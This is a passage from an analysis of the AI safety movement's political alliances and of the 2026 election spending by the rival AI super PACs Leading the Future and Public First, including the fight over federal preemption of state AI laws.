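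Leicht's prediction about what would follow has not come true. After Sacks left the White House, the officials who pressed for safeguards included the treasury secretary and the chief of staff, neither of them an anti-technology populist. The administration kept fighting state laws in 2026 but moved towards the safety groups' position on testing, mostly because of what new models could do and the damage they had done.

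### Choosing allies on the right or the left

Some people in the AI safety movement thought their colleagues had chosen the wrong partners. They argued that researchers who study bias and unfairness in AI already supported technical safety work and rules for developers, and had more in common with the safety groups than national conservatives did. Conservatives mostly wanted to limit where people use AI, which does little to make powerful models safer. They also had less influence over Trump than the technology investors did. On this view, conservatives were useful only as occasional tie-breakers in a single campaign, such as the one against the moratorium.

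The criticism describes the July 2025 vote quite accurately, because Democrats needed a few Republican votes that more allies on the left could not have supplied. The safety groups also had not chosen one side over the other, since both progressive and Christian conservative groups signed the June 2025 letter.

The critics were also right about who had influence over Trump. In May 2026 he listened to Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg on testing, not to Bannon.

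Progressives had good reason to be uneasy about Bannon, whose programme supports a president they oppose on nearly everything else. The partners managed that unease mostly by keeping their distance from one another. It did not break up the campaign, as unions and consumer groups continued to oppose preemption in 2026.

The alliance could hurt the safety groups more from January 2027, when Democrats will control Congress and the groups will need them to write any bill. Some Democratic offices may hold the groups' ties to Humans First against them, given who founded it and Amy Kremer's part in the rally of 6 January 2021. Unlike the quarrel with Sacks, this problem would come from the alliance itself.

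### The super PACs

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025, a month after the Senate vote. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The network wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors.

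Leicht warned that October that such a fund might not need to spend its money. It could call congressional offices, mention its $100 million, and list groups that had opposed the moratorium. Few offices would risk an expensive primary to stay in touch with organisations whose cause voters barely noticed. In November, Leading the Future committed $10 million to a three-week push for preemption, and news of a rival fund for AI safety came out at about the same time. Leicht reports that a key figure behind the rival fund compared a vote for preemption to a vote for the Iraq War, which opponents could use against a politician for years.

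That rival became Public First, which has a separate committee for each party. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not go to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026). NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent more than $63 million on the 2026 elections, by its own count, and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million.

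Much of the money went to the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where Bores was running and Leading the Future chose him as its first target. He had been some way behind the leaders, and Weigel describes the attack as a boost to his campaign. The advertisements attacked his past work at Palantir, whose software immigration authorities use for deportations, according to Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’*. One of Palantir's founders was among Leading the Future's backers. The advertisements did not defend preemption or criticise the RAISE Act.

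Stan reports that Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June. Sledge, using federal records, puts the two networks' spending on Bores at $21.3 million, about 42 percent of their total primary spending.

It is hard to say how much the defeat hurt the safety groups. Leicht writes that Lasher had been the expected nominee from the start, and Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. But the groups lost a legislator who had written a frontier AI law, and their opponents could claim to have beaten him. Leicht also thinks the spending scared politicians. He writes that leaders in Congress were encouraging members not to take a position on AI, and that some early donors were disappointed.

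Leading the Future may have fared worse. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again. The group then turned to safer races. Sledge found just before the election that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. In those races, Leading the Future spent the most to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost.

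Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. These records are hard to compare because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI Act.

The alliance did not cause most of this spending. Leading the Future targeted people who wrote or defended state AI laws, starting with a Democrat. It would have had the same reason to attack the safety groups even if Bannon had never taken an interest in AI. A deal like the one Leicht proposed might have redirected some of the money, but the groups refused to make one as much because of their own judgement about timing as because of their partners.

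### Public First's Republicans

Public First spent some money specifically to keep Republicans in the coalition. Its Republican committee, Defending Our Values, supported candidates in Texas. It also supported Rhett Marques and Scott Singer in crowded House primaries, according to Fox News' *Two House races take center stage* (2026). In July 2026, Public First's nonprofit announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

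Public First's opponents outspent it on Republicans in some places. Texas Public Radio's *AI-aligned super PACs are pouring millions into Texas congressional races* (2026) reported that the two networks had spent $2.8 million for at least seven Texas candidates by mid-March. Leading the Future's Republican committee accounted for more than three quarters of that, leaving less than $700,000 for Public First's two committees. Both sides ran advertisements that did not mention AI. Candidates who won with such help had no public promise on AI to keep and no sign that the issue had mattered to voters.

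There is no good evidence that Public First's money kept any Republican opposed to preemption. Several of the Republicans it backed lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The winners did not have to vote on preemption before the election, because neither chamber held a floor vote on it in 2026. Hawley, Paul and Collins had taken their positions in 2025, before Public First existed.

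Celeste Maloy is the most promising case. Public First supported her, she has proposed legislation on testing AI for nuclear risks, and she helped write the bipartisan outline in November. But the conservative project was promoting safeguards, not state power, and a Republican could agree with Public First on testing and still vote to preempt state laws.

Leading the Future's spending on Republican candidates did not reliably win their support for its funders' positions. The network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds in Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI regulation, which its funders oppose. In the spring it also backed Obernolte as a "proven legislative champion" for the industry, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. He later introduced a bill that would let the government suspend a frontier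 model.

Public First's link to Anthropic is awkward for the alliance because populists joined the campaign largely out of distrust of AI companies, and Anthropic is among the safety movement's biggest funders. The Humans First pledge against taking AI companies' money covers Anthropic too.
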